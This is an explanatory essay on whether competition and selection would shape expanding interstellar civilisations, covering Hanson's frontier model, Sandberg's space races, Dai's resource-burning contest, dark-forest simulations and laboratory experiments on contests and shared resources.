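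But perfect copying prevents only new variation. If two civilisations, or two factions in one civilisation, launch probes with different goals, accurate copying preserves the difference, and the faster-spreading design makes up a larger share of the probes in each generation. Perfect copying prevents selection only if all the probes start with the same design, which a single civilisation might manage but separate civilisations would not.

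A central government could force settlers to stay alike. Hanson thinks it would have the best chance of doing so early, while the home system was still growing and inventing, because it could send richer and more advanced expeditions after anyone who broke the rules. Once growth slowed and everyone had the same technology, settlers who had travelled far enough, fast enough, would be out of its reach. Hanson also expects selection to weaken behind the frontier, because even an inefficient, moderately developed settlement could fend off invaders.

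### When competition decides the future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi studies the more general question of when competition, rather than choice, determines how the world develops. The spread of farming is one example. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, though probably few of them would have chosen this outcome for humanity.

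Assadi argues that any of three conditions could prevent such an outcome. A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but hardly anyone wants. Separate groups could agree to restrain themselves, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s, when they drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one place each day. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that a group could live as it liked without fear of conquest, as the people of the Andaman Islands could before farming societies had ships that could reach them.

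If competition is bound to decide the future when all three conditions are absent, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

If each of these is 50%, competition has at least a 12.5% chance of deciding the future. Getting the figure below 1% would require about 80% confidence in each safeguard, given that the others had failed. Assadi does not endorse any particular numbers, but uses the formula to argue that nobody should dismiss the possibility without strong beliefs about at least one of the three.

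Assadi considers only humanity, but notes Lukas Finnveden's point that the same problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet. They would have no common government, at least at first, so the first probability in the formula would be 1. Even if both had escaped competition at home, they would need an agreement with each other or an advantage for defenders to escape it again.

Competition could also shape behaviour without changing what anyone ultimately wants. Assadi describes groups that compete as hard as they must while they are in danger and pursue their own values once they are safe. If all patient groups did this, whatever their values, they would expand in the same way, and an observer could learn little from their expansion about how they meant to use the resources or treat their neighbours later.

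### Filters that favour restraint and filters that favour expansion

Several writers have argued that selection makes old civilisations peaceful or modest. Carl Sagan thought that some civilisations limit their most dangerous technologies in time and others perish. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, suggest that uncooperative civilisations may tend to die out early, so a long-lived one that explores the galaxy may have outgrown its aggression.

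Sagan and William Newman also proposed a filter that acts on individuals within a civilisation. *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (Nielsen, 2017) quotes their argument that people who had conquered ageing would have to limit their numbers strictly, and that travel between stars would be more dangerous than life at home. If a taste for risk is partly inherited, the adventurous would die out, leaving a population deeply attached to stability and opposed to colonisation. But Sagan and Newman assumed that the adventurous did not start out with more descendants than everyone else. If some of them reached empty planets and multiplied there, their type could become more common even if most of them died on the way.

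Papagiannis (1988), in *The Evolution of Technological Civilizations*, argued that growth acts as a filter on which civilisations last. If moving resources between stars is unrealistic, a civilisation can last for one to ten million years only if its use of matter and energy hardly grows. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts and the Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶, so with growth of 1% a year our use would reach the Sun's whole output in roughly 3,100 years. To spread the same increase over a million years, growth would have to average 0.003% a year.

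Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, reach a similar conclusion from studies of cities, whose output and energy use rise faster than their populations. Such growth leads to a crisis unless innovations arrive at ever shorter intervals. Wong and Bartlett propose that planetary civilisations either collapse or give up growth in time to avoid collapse, but a pattern found among cities that trade with one another may not hold for a whole planet.

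These limits apply to growth in one place. If settlers lived on local materials, each settlement could stop growing once it had filled its system, while the number of settlements kept rising. Baum and colleagues recognise this possibility and warn that even a sustainable civilisation might destroy humanity if it expanded as fast as sustainability allowed.

A selection effect in the opposite direction favours civilisations that expand. In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) argues that advanced civilisations are more likely to become compact and efficient than to build empires. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) accepts that most may not expand, but points out that the few that choose to will end up with nearly all the resources.

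Which filter prevails depends on how much more often warlike or expansive civilisations die and how much faster they multiply. Suppose nine civilisations in ten are warlike, and that in every 10,000 years a warlike civilisation has a 40% chance of destroying itself and a peaceful one has a 10% chance. If none settles another planet, about 86% of those left after 100,000 years will be peaceful.

Now suppose that each surviving warlike settlement founds one more every 10,000 years, that each settlement faces a separate risk, and that peaceful civilisations stay at home. The number of warlike settlements grows by 20% in each period (0.6 × 2 = 1.2), while the number of peaceful ones falls by 10%. After 100,000 years, more than 99% of settlements are warlike. But if peaceful civilisations expand at the same rate, about 86% of settlements are again peaceful. Selection can therefore act through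 both self-destruction and expansion, which together favour civilisations that spread without fighting among themselves.

The outcome would be different if war in one settlement usually spread to the rest, since founding more of them would then give little protection. The timing of settlement also matters, because a civilisation that destroys itself before it has a second self-sufficient home leaves no descendants, however fast it would have spread. Selection can act on how a civilisation treats strangers only if it meets them often enough for that treatment to affect how many of its settlements survive. If such meetings are rare, a lineage could fill much of a galaxy while keeping whatever attitude to outsiders it had when it left home.

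## Colonisation races: how much would be wasted?

Even if a lineage rarely meets outsiders, its own settlements may race one another to the next empty star as they multiply. In the asteroid belt example, two civilisations used up 80 units of metal racing to divide 100, without any violence. A race for a galaxy might be just as wasteful or waste almost nothing, depending on how much extra territory a racer can gain by using more resources.

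### Hanson's frontier

The cosmic commons is the unclaimed matter and energy of the reachable universe, open to whoever arrives first. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models how settlers would spread through it. In the model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered "oases" such as stars. Ships called "seeds" land at an oasis, grow a colony there and launch more seeds.

Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first. He also assumes that settlers' values vary or can change, that each colony makes its own decisions, that the wave of settlement has been spreading for many generations, and that technology has stopped improving. He ignores differences in how hard an oasis is to defend. Under these assumptions, settlers race to reach oases but don't fight wars over them.

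Under these assumptions, the settlers at the leading edge are the ones who advance fastest, whatever their ancestors wanted. Let x be the distance from one colony to the next, and T the time between generations, including both the years spent growing and the flight. Dust and breakdowns destroy many seeds on the way, so let G be the average number from each colony that survive to found another. The strategy that wins at the frontier is the one that

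maximises x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

If G is below 1, the lineage dies out. If it is above 1, the settlers could have left a little earlier with fewer seeds, and a rival who does so will overtake them. G is therefore exactly 1 at the frontier.

For example, suppose each flight covers 10 light years in 20 years, and one seed in eight survives it. A new colony has enough resources to launch one seed, and its resources double every 10 years.

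| Years spent growing | Seeds launched | Average survivors | Years per generation | Light years advanced per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.5 | 40 | 25, until the lineage dies out |
| 30 | 8 | 1 | 50 | 20 |
| 40 | 16 | 2 | 60 | 16.7 |

Settlers who wait 40 years before launching seeds double their numbers in every generation, but after 1,000 years they are 33 light years behind those who wait 30, and wherever they arrive, others have already landed. The settlers who wait 30 years win the race even though they lose seven of every eight seeds they launch.

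Frontier settlers would also give up a lot for tougher seeds. Suppose only one seed in a trillion survives a flight, and the danger is the same at every point along the way. Seeds twice as tough would have a one in a million chance, the square root of the original odds. A trillion ordinary seeds or a million tough ones would then yield one survivor on average, so a colony could use up to a million times the resources on each tough seed and do at least as well.

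Some settlers fall behind through bad luck. If they keep their ancestors' preferences, they hurry to catch up instead of staying to build a lasting civilisation. They use whatever supports fast growth and leave the rest. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He expects that there will be few inhabitants and vast unused resources long after the colonisation wave has passed, possibly including most of the starlight and the mass of the stars.

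Unused resources are not necessarily wasted, because somebody might use them later. Hanson allows that a slower wave of settlers content with slow growth could follow, and says leaving such waves out is perhaps the model's most serious omission. A second wave from the same origin at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover about half as much volume by any given date, since 0.79³ is roughly 0.49.

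The race would also be less wasteful if settlers coordinated over large regions. In March 1998 Wei Dai asked Hanson whether competing regions would then need speed only at their borders, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but said somebody would have to work out a model to see. In his later essay on a hardscrapple frontier, he says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era. He notes that genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but that nature has little coordination on any larger scale.

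### What speed requires

Hanson's model does not specify how much matter a settler must give up to go faster. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) calculates the minimum that physics allows.

Suppose a civilisation commits a certain mass to a launch. It makes a fraction f of this into probes and converts the rest into energy to accelerate them, with no losses. Each kilogram of probe then has (1 − f)/f kilograms of fuel behind it, which supplies (1 − f)c²/f joules. According to relativity, a kilogram moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of (γ − 1)c², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Setting the two energies equal gives γ = 1/f, so

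v = c√(1 − f²).

The table shows how quickly the returns diminish. The last column applies Sandberg's formula for a probe that has to stop at its destination using a perfect rocket, one whose exhaust is pure light.

| Fraction made into probes (f) | Speed, as a share of light speed | Mass committed per kilogram of probe | Years behind a light signal after 1,000 light years | Mass committed per kilogram landed |
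|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.6% | 2 kg | 155 | 7.5 kg |
| 0.27 | 96.3% | 3.7 kg | 39 | 27 kg |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 10 kg | 5 | 200 kg |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 100 kg | 0.05 | 20,000 kg |

Committing 10 kilograms of mass per kilogram of probe, instead of 2, gets the probe there 150 years sooner. Increasing this from 10 to 100 saves only another five years. In Sandberg's calculation, a civilisation that wants to reach every destination within a sphere at the same moment, with the farthest probes travelling at almost the speed of light, can make about 27% of the mass into probes.

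Real engines would need more. A fusion rocket braking from half the speed of light would have to start with about 100 kilograms for every kilogram it landed. On the longest journeys, the expansion of space would help slow the rocket.

Diminishing returns would not stop a race on their own. If the first to land takes everything, a lead of one day is as good as a lead of a century, and the five years saved over 1,000 light years become five million over a billion light years. But dust and gas limit how fast a probe can go. A dust grain can blow a fast probe apart, and the thin gas between the stars hits the probe as a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light, though a long thin probe could go faster. Once a probe is near its limit, extra fuel hardly helps.

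The resources needed to reach the limit are also small compared with those the settlers would gain. By Sandberg's figures, the mass of one solar system could send thousands of tonnes of probes at 96% of light speed towards each of 10²² stars. Even γ = 100 million, far beyond what dust would probably allow, takes about a hundred million times as much launch energy as γ = 2. If a launch at γ = 2 used up a whole solar system, the faster launch would use up about 0.04% of the stars in the Milky Way. Sandberg concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste significant resources unless settlers compete by launching ever more probes.

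### Who would win

Suppose two groups from the same civilisation start at the same time and place, one with 60% of the available resources and the other with 40%. The richer group can send probes of the same mass to every destination the poorer group chooses and use its extra energy to make them faster, so it arrives first everywhere. Sandberg finds that when each group can see what the other is doing, the richer one pre-empts the poorer one completely.

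The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to its favourite targets, but the richer group could respond by doing the same. The poorer group's best hope is surprise, so it has reason to launch secretly or choose its targets at random. If surprise is impossible, the poorer group has no reason to race, because it would give up resources and gain nothing. A large and visible inequality could therefore prevent waste, though the split would be extremely unequal.

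Such an inequality might appear very early. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that whoever first builds a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would have a good chance of gaining a decisive advantage, if nobody already had one. The competition between human groups might then end before anyone left for another star. Civilisations that arose around different stars would not share a starting point.

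Launching first matters less than it seems. Over a billion light years, travelling faster by one part in a billion saves at least a year, so it is worth waiting a year for. A group that expects its technology to improve may do better to delay, and rational competitors might all wait until they had little left to invent. But a poorer group may prefer to slip away early, because it would lose an open race later.

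A group can also overtake a faster rival by gathering resources close to home. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups race to a destination 200 light years away. The richer group has 80% of a solar system's resources, travels at 83% of the speed of light and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 55% of the speed of light and would need 361 years. If it first expands through the neighbourhood and then uses everything it has collected for the trip, it can arrive after 214 years. It has to gather for at least seven years to become fast enough, and for no more than 40 to leave in time. The richer group loses only because it neglected nearby resources that it could have reached first.

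When rivals start from different planets, the distance between civilisations determines where they race. Territory close to home is safe but limited, and somebody else has probably already claimed very distant territory. Sandberg therefore advises civilisations that know roughly how far apart they are to concentrate on territory at that distance. There is no race between civilisations so rare that the expansion of space keeps their territories from ever meeting.

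### More ships instead of faster ships

When both sides' probes are as fast as possible, each side can improve its odds only by sending more of them. Sandberg compares these extra probes to lottery tickets and warns that sending them can use up any amount of resources.

Wei Dai, who devised the button game described earlier, has proposed a simple model of this. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns part of what it owns, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to the amounts burned. If A burns a and B burns b, then A ends up with

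0.5 − a + a/(a + b)

galaxies. This is a contest, a game in which rivals spend resources to raise their share, or their chance, of winning a prize.

If A burns slightly more of the first galaxy, it gains b/(a + b)² of the second for each extra unit burned. It should keep burning more until this rate falls to 1. The players are in the same position, so in equilibrium a = b and 1/(4a) = 1, which gives a = 0.25. Each player burns half of what it owns, wins half of the second galaxy and ends up with 0.75. If they had agreed to burn nothing and split the second galaxy equally, each would have had 1.

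The burning gains neither side anything, since each would have won half anyway. But a player that stopped while the other continued would get none of the second galaxy and end up with only 0.5. As with the bargaining range in disputes over territory already held, both sides would prefer a peaceful division, but here neither can simply defend its half.

The waste grows with the number of players and shrinks when the prize is less responsive to spending. Suppose there are n equal players and the prize is worth V. Suppose also that doubling one player's spending multiplies its odds against each of the others by 2ʳ. In Dai's version r is 1, so doubling the spending doubles the odds. For values of r up to 1, and if the players can afford it, they burn a total of

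rV(n − 1)/n.

| Responsiveness (r) | Share of prize burned, 2 players | 10 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 45% | 49.5% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 9% | 9.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.99% |

Responsiveness affects the amount wasted far more than the number of players does. With r at 0.01, even a hundred rivals together waste less than 1% of the prize. Spending on speed probably belongs near the bottom of the table once probes are close to their maximum speed, because more fuel barely changes their arrival time. Spending on more probes could belong at the top, if each extra probe is as likely as any other to land first.

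A contest between fleets might waste more than any case in the table. If the larger fleet nearly always wins, a small increase in spending can decide the outcome. At r = 2, two players together spend as much as the prize is worth. The resources spent on ships are lost even if the smaller fleet withdraws without a fight.

The share wasted also depends on how large the prize is compared with what the players already own. If Dai's two players were competing for a million galaxies instead of one, each would burn everything it had, but together they would lose only one galaxy, a millionth of the prize. Waste would therefore be severe across the universe only if the winners burned each new territory in the race for the next. If they can do this at every stage, two players could lose about half of everything they reach.

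### How much would be lost?

Hanson's paper never estimates what fraction of the cosmic commons would be lost, though its title suggests most of it. The model is compatible with a very small fraction. Suppose the race for a galaxy lasts a million years and the settlers use all the starlight emitted in that time to go faster. A star like the Sun turns about seven parts in 100 trillion of its mass into light each year, or about seven parts in 100 million over a million years, and it can go on shining for billions of years afterwards.

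In an online discussion with Dai, one researcher said they had once thought Hanson was probably right that settlers who did not coordinate would squander most of a galaxy's resources. After looking into the question, they put the chance at about 30%. They argued that speed brings diminishing returns, that fast probes need more shielding, and that a star's long-term energy is hard to use up quickly. Settlers could probably also reach every star in a galaxy in one or two flights, which would leave few generations for selection to favour the fastest. The researcher thought this last argument was weaker for travel between galaxies, and that nobody yet had a strong argument either way.

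Dai accepts that going faster may stop being worthwhile, but argues that a civilisation could still gain by sending more colony ships, escorted by warships. Others in the discussion doubted that most of the matter in the universe could contribute to such an effort. A probe that stops halfway has to build an industry before it can launch anything, and by then the frontier may be far ahead. Dai's answer assumes that direct flights are practical only up to a limit, perhaps ten times the typical distance between galaxies, so settlers along the way will still have unclaimed targets within range. It also assumes that they can convert a star's mass into energy quickly, for instance by feeding it to small black holes, which would give them enough fuel to compete for those targets.

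The disagreement is therefore mostly about engineering. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a launch in which probes go directly from one solar system to every reachable galaxy, so the race leaves most of the universe's matter unused. Settlers could burn much more of it if flights have to be short and they can consume stars quickly. Nobody knows how far a probe could fly or how quickly anyone could consume a star, so we cannot assume heavy waste in the resource-competition model, even where a race is certain.

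If energy will be worth far more in the distant future, as the aestivation hypothesis holds, a race could lose a great deal by using energy early, even if it burned little matter and achieved something. Sandberg warns that rivals who have lost contact can no longer agree to wait. The correction by Bennett and colleagues implies that a civilisation would avoid most of this loss if it had not yet used up the temperature differences around it.

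### Locust-like values

The racers discussed so far all want resources for later use, which gives them a reason to avoid burning too much. Settlers with locust-like values want expansion for its own sake and don't want to save resources for anything else. In Hanson's model, selection at the frontier favours settlers who behave this way.

Civilisations that are indifferent to burning resources create a different problem from ordinary waste. If two civilisations both want to keep their resources, burning those resources leaves both worse off, and both would welcome an enforceable agreement to stop. If one of them doesn't mind the burning, its indifference gives it an advantage, and it has no reason of its own to stop.

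Dai's contest can show how large the advantage might be. If one player is a locust that cares only about how much of the second galaxy it wins, it burns its entire half of the first. The other player, which still wants to maximise what it has at the end, does best by burning about 0.21 of a galaxy.

| | Two ordinary players | Ordinary player against a locust |
|---|---|---|
| Burned by the ordinary player | 0.25 | 0.21 |
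| Burned by its rival | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary player's share of the second galaxy | 50% | 29% |
| Ordinary player's final holding | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The locust wins 71% of the new galaxy without being richer or cleverer. Its advantage shrinks if spending has less effect. With r at 0.1, it still burns everything but wins only 57%, and the ordinary player ends up with 0.90.

Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is that agents with one set of values can do as well as agents with another, because they can copy whatever works. A civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy people can fight, bargain and expand exactly as a civilisation that wants paper clips would, then pursue its own goals once the race is over. If the assumption is right, competition determines how everyone behaves during the race but not whose values prevail afterwards.

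Copying may work better against locusts than the table suggests. A patient civilisation could send out its probes at full speed with instructions to do nothing but expand until they have reached the last available galaxies, and then start building something worthwhile. The instructions would add very little to the data that a self-copying probe already has to carry. If they slowed the probe by one part in 100 billion, it would be about five weeks late after 10 billion years. Chance differences in launch dates and collisions with dust would matter much more.

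This reply depends on the reachable universe containing limited resources. If unclaimed matter were endless, even the smallest difference in speed would eventually let faster settlers surround slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them. With limited resources, the race ends before tiny differences add up. The limit also reduces the incentive to burn resources as the race goes on, because each new colony has fewer places left to send its descendants, and a civilisation that wants to use its resources has no reason to burn the last galaxy it reaches.

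If the locusts burn a lot of resources at every stage, a patient civilisation that copies them still has to burn nearly as much to keep up, which leaves less for its own goals. It must also be able to build probes that keep the same purpose for billions of years.

Other values could be a handicap even without locusts. A civilisation that wants to think carefully about what is worth doing may launch later than one that does not. One that refuses to lie or cause suffering has fewer strategies, and one with fragile inhabitants has more to defend. In Dai's button game, the player that cared less about ruin got its way because the other could not make the same threat. These examples conflict with the strategy-stealing assumption because one side finds the winning strategy itself unacceptable.

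Whether anyone could bargain with locusts depends on what they want. In the example, the locust would prefer a guaranteed 75% of the second galaxy to the 71% it wins by burning everything. The ordinary player would then have 0.75 instead of 0.59, so both would gain. But the locust would still own half of the first galaxy and have no other use for it. It could break the agreement and burn its half to claim more, which makes this a commitment problem. A locust that valued rapid consumption itself might refuse even a deal it could be sure of.

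The alternative is to prevent anyone from creating locusts, or to stop the locusts while they are weak. Somebody would have to watch what every settlement builds, including settlements many light years away, for as long as new settlers could leave. A government with that power could also suppress harmless changes. A ban would have to be nearly universal to work, so it would be much easier to impose before settlers left their home system.

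### Holding what has been claimed

The other main reply to the fear of locusts is defence dominance. An attacker has to send its forces across light years, while the defenders can use a whole star's energy against them. The first settlers might therefore need only a small fraction of their resources to stay safe. Locusts could win more than their share of the empty territory, but they could not then take territory that others had settled.

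One informal estimate puts the chance of defence dominance in space at about 80%, and the expected loss from letting locusts compete freely at about 20% of the total value. The second figure follows from the first only if locusts take everything when attack has the advantage and almost nothing when defence does. But locusts would do some damage even if defence has the advantage, because strong defences protect a galaxy only after somebody has settled it.

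Another reason Sandberg treats claimed resources as safe is that defenders can threaten to destroy them before an invader captures them. This should deter an attacker that wants the territory, even a locust, which would be left with no fuel for its next flight. It would not deter an attacker that only wanted its neighbour gone, because destroying the resources would further that aim.

The most efficient structures, such as vast, thin swarms of collectors, might also be the easiest to hit, because they could not dodge quickly enough. Their owners would then have to choose between safety and efficiency, and any efficiency they gave up for safety would be another loss from rivalry. Settlements within one planetary system would be even more exposed, because weapons could reach them quickly.

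Weapons that set off a chain reaction could eliminate the defender's advantage. The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If a small group could cause it, no amount of local defence would help. Causing it would not gain the group any territory, so a group competing only for resources would have little reason to use it, except as a threat.

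Strong defences also make a claim more valuable. If settlers have an even chance of losing a new galaxy to a later attack, it is worth about half as much to them as one they are sure to keep. In Dai's contest the amount burned is proportional to the value of the prize, so making every claim secure would double the amount burned in the race.

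## Simulations and laboratory experiments

Computer simulations can follow civilisations through thousands of decisions, and laboratory experiments can test whether people behave as the equations predict. These methods can show which assumptions lead to which behaviour, but not which assumptions are true of civilisations around different stars, because nobody has observed any. The most useful results therefore come from studies in which researchers changed one assumption, such as how much an attacker minds attacking or whether the players can talk, and saw the outcome change.

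### A simulated war with nothing to win

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated two civilisations that could destroy each other but had no resource to divide. Each has a technology level between 0 and 1 that determines how far it can see and strike. The level rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. At every step, one randomly chosen civilisation attacks, hides or does nothing. Hiding makes a civilisation look less advanced. An attack instantly destroys a weaker civilisation within range, which then has to start again from nothing.

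A civilisation loses 1 point when its rival destroys it, and may lose something by hiding. Each attack changes the attacker's score by a fixed amount between −0.2 and 0.1, which mainly represents its moral attitude to destroying others. A successful attacker takes nothing from its victim.

| Effect of each attack on the attacker's score | Attacks as a share of all actions |
|---|---|
| Positive | About half |
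| Zero | About a quarter |
| Negative | Very few |

In a typical run from the first two rows, one civilisation becomes much stronger and keeps attacking the other before it can recover. If attacking raises its score, the stronger civilisation attacks on every turn it gets, which is about half of all turns. If attacking has no effect on its score, it attacks on only about half of its own turns. By then the other civilisation is so weak that the stronger one can't plan far enough ahead to see any benefit or harm in another attack.

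Kuusela and Roy call civilisations that lose 0.1 points per attack "weakly universalist", because they put some value on others' survival. This penalty is larger than the name suggests, since it is a tenth of what a civilisation loses by dying. Such a civilisation should therefore accept an almost 10% risk of its own destruction to avoid carrying out a single attack.

Kuusela and Roy then looked at a strong civilisation that might soon fall behind a weak one. A strong civilisation without scruples always attacked, while the choice of one with scruples depended on how it expected its rival to behave. If it assumed that the rival acted at random, it became more likely to attack as it grew surer that the rival would overtake it, since a powerful rival might strike for no reason. If it assumed that the rival could reason and had the same scruples, it never attacked, because a rival that had pulled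 ahead would have nothing to fear and so no reason to strike.

When each civilisation thought there was a 50% chance that the other had no scruples, the strong one sometimes struck first, in up to 23% of runs. The margin of error on that figure is almost ±25 percentage points, so on its own it is compatible with no attacks. But Kuusela and Roy made four estimates for civilisations that were nearly certain of being overtaken, and all four were between 14% and 23%. In the 16 corresponding estimates without this doubt about the rival, the strong civilisation never attacked. The effect is therefore probably real, though its size is very uncertain. The weak civilisation also hid more often, in 31% to 50% of runs instead of at most 8%.

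These attacks can't be evidence for the resource-competition model, because the simulated universe contains nothing to compete for. Treating a positive score for attacking as the value of plunder would assume that plunder is worthwhile, which the model's supporters need to show. The design also leaves out most of what might deter an attacker. Each civilisation knows where the other is, strikes arrive without delay, no survivors retaliate and no third party is watching. Kuusela and Roy present this as a special case, and note that even a simple message such as "I am not a threat" might change the result.

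### What makes simulated civilisations strike

In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou ran two simulations with more civilisations, in which strikes travel at the speed of light and can fail. The first has 100 civilisations, each of which inherits tendencies to broadcast or hide and to strike or spare those it finds. When one dies, a copy of a survivor replaces it, usually with the same tendencies. Survivors with more peaceful contacts are more likely to be copied.

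In the standard version, a tenth of civilisations are hostile and strike everyone they find, and 70% of strikes succeed. Broadcasting fell from 70% of civilisations to at most 5% in all 12 runs, and striking fell to at most 2% among civilisations that were not hostile. The fall in striking was surprising because striking is the safer choice under Ou's two-player theory whenever more than 45% of strikes succeed. The theory assumes that each side has found the other, but in the simulation the victim usually had not found its attacker, so the strike removed no immediate danger and might reveal the attacker to everyone else. Striking survived only when hostile civilisations were common, 95% of strikes succeeded and nobody else could see the strikes.

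In Ou's second simulation, civilisations grow, learn from what they see and choose the action most likely to keep them alive. Strikes became common again, but almost all were against weaker civilisations. Non-hostile civilisations struck 68% of the civilisations they found that were at least five times smaller than themselves, 1% of those about their own size and none of those that were larger. The next table shows how changes to the simulation affected the share they struck.

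| Version of the simulation | Found civilisations struck by one that is not hostile (median) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 36% |
| No hostile civilisations | 37% |
| No sudden technological leaps | 18% |
| Others notice strikes more often | 14% |
| Each strike is 100 times as costly | 1% |
| No growth, and all equally capable | 0% |

Removing the hostile civilisations made almost no difference. The most important factor was whether a strong civilisation could eliminate a small neighbour with little risk or use of resources before the neighbour grew.

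In this simulation, civilisations with overlapping territories share the resources there, and new ones can arise only on unclaimed ground. But a civilisation deciding whether to strike considers only its own survival, and Ou did not test what happens when resources become more or less plentiful. The last row of the table gives results with both growth and inequality removed, so it can't show the effect of scarcity either. Ou chose the settings and offers the results as illustrations, not evidence about the universe.

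Kwan Hong Tan's agent-based model, published in September 2026, also lets civilisations enter and leave a galaxy. According to Dam, Tan concluded that a dark forest arises only under some conditions. One rule makes civilisations more hostile after they see an attack, so the simulation can show what might follow if fear spread, but not whether fear would spread.

Other simulations assume even more of the conflict. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer, 2024) simulates civilisations in a galaxy of 200 habitable planets. Each planet has a population, a level of technology and an environment that its population depletes. Once a planet's population and technology are high enough, its inhabitants send settlers to the nearest neighbouring planet. If that planet is already inhabited, the two sides fight, because the model allows no other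 kind of contact.

Battle equations devised by the engineer Frederick Lanchester determine who wins. Each side loses people at a rate that depends on the enemy's numbers and effectiveness, so an army's strength is proportional to its effectiveness times the square of its size. In one example, 3,000 fighters with an effectiveness of 0.1 meet 2,000 with an effectiveness of 0.3. Their strengths are 900,000 and 1,200,000, so the smaller army wins, with 1,000 fighters left.

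Even with compulsory battles, the older civilisation did not always conquer the galaxy. Two civilisations that started at about the same time each ended up with roughly half the galaxy. When one started earlier, it sometimes wiped out the other and sometimes left it a few planets. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer don't report how often each outcome occurred. Each planet could send only a limited number of expeditions, and the small civilisation survived because its neighbour had used up its expeditions or had no suitable planets nearby. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer suggest that large civilisations may spare small ones for lack of interest, but the simulation did not model interest.

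*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (2024) used AI language models to play alien civilisations. Those with a "militaristic" outlook attacked weaker neighbours, which the paper presents as empirical evidence for Stephen Hawking's warning against revealing our location. However, the programmers had given militaristic civilisations a fixed doctrine of overwhelming pre-emptive force. The simulation shows what happens to the weak neighbours of such a civilisation, but gives no reason to expect that one exists.

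### People sharing a resource

Experiments with people avoid this problem to some extent, since the experimenter sets the rules but the participants decide what to do. In the best-known experiments on shared resources, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, had groups of eight people repeatedly invest tokens for money. A token earned a fixed 5 units in a private account. Tokens in the shared account earned more at first, but less as the group put more in, much as each extra boat in a fishery reduces the catch of the others. If the group invested X tokens there, it received

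23X − 0.25X²

units, which the players shared in proportion to their investments. After subtracting the 5 units that each token could have earned privately, the gain from the shared resource was 18X − 0.25X². This is greatest at 36 tokens, where it is 324 units. But a player who considers only their own earnings will go on investing beyond that point, because the others bear most of the loss. In the Nash equilibrium each player invests 8 tokens, making 64 altogether, and the gain falls to 128 units, about 40% of the maximum.

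The table shows the results when each player had 25 tokens per round. In some versions the group could talk face to face. In others, players could pay a fee to fine somebody they thought was taking too much.

| Rules | Share of the maximum gain achieved | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion and no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
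| Fines without discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, with fines imposed by the experimenters' rules | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, after which the group chose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Without discussion, people did even worse than the equilibrium of purely selfish players. In the first three rows, no enforceable agreement divided the resources, as the fourth premise of the resource-competition model requires. Yet repeated discussion more than tripled the gain, although nobody could punish a player who broke a promise. The paper's title refers to Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words. In this experiment, discussion alone worked better than punishment alone, because players who could punish but had no agreement spent so much on punishing one another that they lost most of what they gained.

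The groups that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the fines may not explain all of their success. It is also unclear how much discussion would help between stars. The players could see one another's faces, shared a language and many ideas about fairness, and learned the results of each round immediately. Two civilisations that have to wait a century for a reply have none of these advantages. The experiment does show that scarcity and the absence of enforcement are not enough to predict how much a group will waste.

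### Contests in the laboratory

People often waste more than theory predicts when they compete directly for a prize. In the usual experiment, players spend money on something like lottery tickets, one ticket wins the prize, and nobody gets their spending back. With two players, each should spend a quarter of the prize in equilibrium, as in Wei Dai's contest for a galaxy.

*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 contest experiments and found that players typically spent more than the equilibrium amount, with a median excess of 72%. At that rate, two players competing for a prize of 100 would spend a total of 86 instead of 50. Four players would spend 129 instead of 75 and lose money as a group.

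Some of the excess is probably due to mistakes, but people also seem to enjoy winning. In Sheremeta's *Experimental Comparison of Multi-Stage and One-Stage Contests* (2010), about 40% of participants spent money trying to win a prize worth nothing. They resemble a mild version of the settlers with locust-like values, who want to expand whether or not they have any use for the territory. A civilisation might not share this taste, since its decisions might come from institutions or machines that calculate better than volunteers in a laboratory. But competition could also favour leaders who like to win.

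Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014), in *Overbidding and Overspreading in Rent-Seeking Experiments*, compared lotteries for the whole prize with contests in which each player received a share in proportion to their spending. The equilibrium was the same, but players spent closer to it when they shared the prize. A race for a galaxy with billions of stars might be more like the shared contest, with each side winning some stars, unless the first arrival can quickly take them all.

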